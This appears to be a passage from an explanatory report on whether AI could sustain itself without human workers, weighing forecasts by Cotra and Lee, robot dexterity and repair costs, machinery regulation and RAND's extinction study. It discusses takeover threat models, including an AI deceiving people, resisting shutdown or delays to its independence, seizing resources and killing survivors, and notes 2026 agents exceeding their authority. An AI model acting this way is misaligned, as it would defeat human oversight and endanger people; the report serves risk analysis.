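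States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. The results are mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and reported in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, and its government saves much of the income in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth has mostly benefited a small elite.

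Norway was already a stable democracy when the oil money arrived, which suggests that countries with strong courts and elections have the best chance of surviving automation. But even the richest oil state still needs people to guard its wells and carry out its orders. Votes and property rights also depend on people, since somebody has to enforce a court's ruling against a president who ignores it. Oil states therefore show what can happen when a government needs fewer taxpayers, but not what would happen if it also needed no soldiers.

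Law and ownership would probably protect people well against unemployment, but much less well against a ruler who commanded a robot army. Safeguards against such a ruler would have to be in place before the army existed, for example by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders and giving several institutions the means to check that it does.

### What the rules restrict

Existing rules on robots and machine tools deal with foreign armies, accidents and spying, but none directly limits how far an industry or an army can operate without people.

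The main international list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that 42 countries each apply through their own export laws. The list covers very accurate machine tools, including many that can move a part or cutting tool along five axes at once. Its entry for robots covers only machines for places with explosives, high radiation or altitudes above 30 kilometres, so it excludes ordinary factory arms and humanoids that unload pallets. Sanctions on Russia go further and cover many ordinary computer-controlled machine tools.

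Export controls can slow a country's arms industry, but they also give the country a reason to make the restricted machines itself. If it succeeded, it would have higher closure, and outsiders would lose one way to restrain it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to make machines safe before selling them in the EU, and an independent body must check safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to stop self-driving mobile machines remotely. Of these rules, this one comes closest to keeping a person in charge. But one supervisor could watch many machines, the owner chooses the supervisor, and the regulation exempts machinery designed for the military or police.

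ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers how the robots are designed and installed. A 2025 revision added requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that work close to people. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not apply to military robots. It is meant to protect workers from robots and does not address whether a factory needs workers.

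American measures mainly concern where a robot comes from. A law passed in December 2023 restricts federal purchases of Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale, with some later exceptions. The Commerce Department began investigating in September 2025 whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, and its investigation can lead to tariffs. These measures may reduce the risk of a foreign government spying through robots used in the United States or disabling them. They also encourage the United States to build its own robot industry, but they do not limit what the American owners of that industry may do with it.

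A rule about independence from human labour would need different measures, such as how long a weapons plant could run if its staff walked out, or how many armed machines one person may command.

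## Whether this is a near-term concern

How soon rules like these are needed depends on three dates that people often confuse: when self-sufficient AI could exist, when partial independence from human workers would matter, and when precautions should start.

Partial independence from human workers would matter well before full self-sufficiency. A ruler planning a coup needs only enough loyal drones to carry it out, and an AI that still needed a few thousand people could bribe or coerce them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who puts human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. He expects economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people to cause that loss, and neither requires robots. His estimates are one person's guess in a social media post, but they illustrate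 how long before extinction control could be lost.

The loss of human control may not have a clear date. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, and a colleague have modelled how AI could erode people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment when we lose it".

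Precautions have to start earlier still, because they take time to put in place. The European Commission proposed the EU's Machinery Regulation in April 2021, and most of it will apply from January 2027, five years and nine months later. A rule on physical independence proposed in October 2026 would apply from July 2032 if it took as long. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable for someone who thinks self-sufficient AI is at least 20 years away, but not for someone who thinks it might exist by 2031.

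### Ten years or fifty

Cotra published her forecast in January 2026, and Lee gave his in their debate in June.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Might happen | Not plausible |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Under 10% |
| Median | Before 2036 | About 2076 |
| Never | No figure | 10% to 20% |

Cotra means that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably "keep living, growing, and evolving for centuries". Lee says his estimate is hard to put a number on and comes from years of writing about robots, which always seem to take longer than people expect. Neither forecast comes from a model, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the percentages.

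Cotra and Lee disagree about how long deployment would take. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype that matched the human body to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. On his schedule, that prototype would already have to exist for AI to be self-sufficient in 2036.

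If Cotra replaced her two years with Lee's 10 to 20, her date would move from 2036 to between 2044 and 2054. This comparison is rough because she counts from capable AI and he counts from a capable robot. Even 2054 is 22 years before Lee's median, so they must also disagree about when the capabilities will arrive.

### Minds or bodies

Companies already make humanoids in the thousands, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra leans towards thinking that software limits the robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful. Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have the robot bodies it needs.

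Cotra compares humanoids to self-driving cars, which she thinks also lacked good software. But cars were already cheap and durable, with a garage in every town, when engineers began to automate them. Humanoids are neither cheap nor durable and have no such repair network, so a breakthrough in software would probably change robotics more slowly than it changed driving.

Some evidence suggests that the AI that controls robots is improving. Cotra points to 2025 Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with small disturbances around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, was less encouraging. According to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*, the February report found that general-purpose AI could excel at complex work yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

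Newer models may do better. *Inspect Robots* (2026) cites two evaluations from September 2026 of how well GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) appeared in October. If general models turn out to control unfamiliar robots well, that will support Cotra's view. If they plan a task correctly but fumble it, the problem is more likely to be the robots' hands.

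### What a hand can feel

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory and warehouse robots, thinks hands are a serious problem for humanoid robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Other nerve endings detect stretching skin or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and sensors in the muscles measure force.

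He describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches, failed to pick up one that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long.

Brooks's main argument is about training data. Figure and Tesla were teaching their humanoids from videos of people using their hands, hoping that enough data would produce dexterity, as it had produced fluent language. But speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from material that people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording touch and playing it back, and a video of a hand does not show how hard it is squeezing.

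Robot hands are also crude. The most common still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold towels but not to plug in a cable.

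Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. If he is right, Cotra's forecast for 2036 could hardly come true through humanoids. Brooks acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in the question. He sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

In the debate, Collier mentions one reply to Brooks, that a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared. Self-driving cars similarly add radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, because cameras cannot do everything a human eye does. Denain and Rivière add that better software often compensates for simple hardware, and that the American company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

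Researchers are also starting to collect data on touch. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a person puts a hand into a device that has a robot hand fixed alongside it. The robot's fingers copy the person's movements, touch sensors record the contact, and the person feels some of the force. Brooks calls this a step beyond video, but a long way from capturing everything a human hand senses.

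The match experiment also shows that a clumsy hand can still be useful, because the woman did light her match, helped by the feeling in the rest of her hand. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked three times the hours would do three-quarters as much work. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

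Brooks's argument is therefore strong against the claim that humanoids trained on video will soon do everything people do, but weaker against the prospect of machines designed to need less dexterity. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models.

### Robots that keep working

Even a dexterous robot might be too expensive to keep running. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days.

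Lee cites Starship, whose delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. He saw them six years before the debate and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not a common sight. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that reliability, repairs and the remaining human labour cost too much for a low-margin business. Collier replies that automating a chip plant would pay far better than delivering lunches. Starship is therefore better evidence about robots in general than about the chip plants AI depends on.

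His other example is Waymo, the American driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. For a robot that handles 1,000 objects a day, that improvement would reduce failures from ten a day to one every ten days. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get permission to use them. A robot in a closed factory would need fewer permits than a taxi, so the AI industry might not have to wait as long for permission.

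Cotra asks whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a person's and production doubled every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but says repair costs may not.

A rough calculation shows why repairs matter more than output. Suppose today's humanoids were good enough, and production doubled every year from the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025. Companies would have built about 33 million by the end of 2035, similar to the number of people Cotra guesses it takes to sustain today's AI. If each robot lasted only two years, about 25 million would still be working, since most would have been built in the previous two years. But if each needed an hour of a technician's time every week, the fleet would need about 625,000 full-time technicians. Once growth stopped, the industry would also have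 to make more than 12 million robots a year just to replace those that wore out.

Cotra's forecast could therefore hold even if robot production grows only modestly, but not if robots need constant human attention. She would answer that robots can do the repairs, but that depends on how intelligent and dexterous they are.

### Getting there without robots

Cotra's ten-year forecast also allows for very capable AI developing small, partly biological replicators. She thinks it is hard to show that the chance of this is very low. In her January post, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

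Lee's experience with robots is a poor guide to this possibility, which would not involve building millions of arms and legs. The disagreement here is about how quickly an AI much more intelligent than people could invent a radically new technology. Nobody has observed such an AI, so this possibility is a reason to be less certain that self-sufficient AI is decades away. It does not by itself support a date as early as 2036.

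### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 three RAND researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) looked for a way AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

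The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though the team could not rule out extinction if an AI combined several diseases and then hunted down isolated groups. It also found that large enough amounts of powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

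In every case, the AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. According to the RAND report, as described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

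This supports the idea that AI's dependence on people protects humanity, but only from extinction and only for now. RAND's requirement is also easier to meet than Cotra's definition. An AI that only had to keep running for a few years while it killed the survivors would not need to make chips or grow, and off-grid solar panels might be enough. The requirement is least convincing for greenhouse gases, which would keep heating the planet for centuries after the AI stopped running.

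The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that warns about such dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that an AI could steal money and hire people to do its physical work. Its main criticism is that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control of the world, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

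A reader replied that this changes the subject, because RAND deliberately studied extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it is still a mistake to use its findings as general reassurance. The Rotterdam comparison also has a weakness, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and Germany then needed soldiers and officials to run the country. An AI would need people or robots to do the same work.

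Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research and measures that would help whatever the source of the threat, such as better pandemic monitoring.

### A forecast from chatbots

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) of the University of Tokyo tried to estimate how hard it would be for AI to sustain itself. He listed 21 technologies it would need, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each technology separately for AI with full human help, with remote help, and with no help on Earth or in space.

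Yamakawa concludes that full independence without human support would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably. In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased. In the fifth, Gemini reversed the order and rated them easiest for AI working alone in space.

This is very weak evidence. Language models produce ratings from what people have written, and few people have written about this question with any expertise. ChatGPT also helped draw up the list of technologies. The models gave some of the highest ratings to ethical judgement, which machines might not need to survive. Since runs of the same model contradict each other so completely, the agreement among the other runs is not reassuring either. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much.

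The figure of 100 years is also for a different scenario from Cotra's. In that scenario, AI systems would develop the technologies without people, whereas Cotra expects companies to develop and use them first. The case in Yamakawa's study closest to Cotra's is development with full human support, which he says might still take several decades.

His point about bargaining is more useful than the ratings. People could delay these technologies to keep AI dependent on humans for longer, but he warns that an AI that wants to survive might resist the delay. If so, it would be safer to decide on any delay before such an AI exists.

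### What official assessments cover

Official assessments mostly deal with software. In its discussion of loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats an AI's persistence as a matter of copying its code and weights, and judges that long autonomous operation is not yet feasible. AI agents have improved since the report was published in February, but the ability to work longer on a computer does not bring them much closer to running a mine.

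The leading laboratories' safety frameworks have a similar focus. In its 2025 version, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. None of the three set a threshold for physical independence, partly because the laboratories designed the frameworks for testing models, not industries.

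The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists warning signs such as deception, resistance to being shut down and unauthorised attempts to obtain resources, including attempts to recruit people. These signs would help people notice an AI that was trying to become independent, but would not show how close it was to succeeding. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority were confined to software, so they provide no evidence about physical self-sufficiency.

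The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is less severe for physical independence, because governments could start by collecting evidence. Asking chip makers and power companies how many people they need on site would take little effort, and the answers would be useful even if Lee turned out to be right.

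### Signs to watch

Staffing figures already exist for some chip factories and nuclear plants. In 2024 the US Commerce Department expected three TSMC plants in Arizona to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or about 2,000 per plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an American trade association, says a nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people.

| Indicator | Latest value | What the value leaves out |
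|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot output | About 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months (Denain and Rivière) | Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing |
| Hand performance | Accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres (Holson's guess); robots typically 3 to 10 times slower than people (Epoch AI) | Results on unfamiliar tasks |
| Hours between failures | No reliable figure for humanoids in general use | How long repairs take, and who does them |
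| Staff per chip plant | About 2,000, as planned in Arizona | Suppliers, and how many staff must be there on a given day |
| Staff per power plant | 500 to 800 at a US nuclear plant; nobody on site most of the time at many wind and solar farms | Fuel suppliers and visiting repair crews |
| People needed to sustain AI | Tens of millions (Cotra's guess) | How many of them an AI could replace quickly |

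The most important indicators have the worst data. Companies announce how many robots they make to impress investors, but they have less reason to disclose how often the robots break. A fall in staff per plant may only mean that the company has moved the work to a contractor.

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they expected to see over the next two or three years. Cotra said she would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics made no progress. If automation of any kind did not take over more of the work of producing AI, she would also conclude that things were moving more slowly than she had thought. She wants to see a graph of how robot hands improve, and to know whether $100 million would be enough to build a very good hand or whether nobody knows how.

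Lee would move towards Cotra's view if the price of humanoids and the difficulty of repairing them fell faster than he expects. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. He would need to see customers using humanoids to replace a growing share of workers before he believed that automation could reach 100% within another decade or so.

They could still interpret the same events differently. If by 2029 specialised machines had taken over much of the work in mines and chip plants, but few companies had bought humanoids, Cotra would point to the increased automation she had predicted in the AI supply chain, while Lee would point to the people still doing the remaining jobs. Judging who was closer to the truth would require counting how many people AI still needed.
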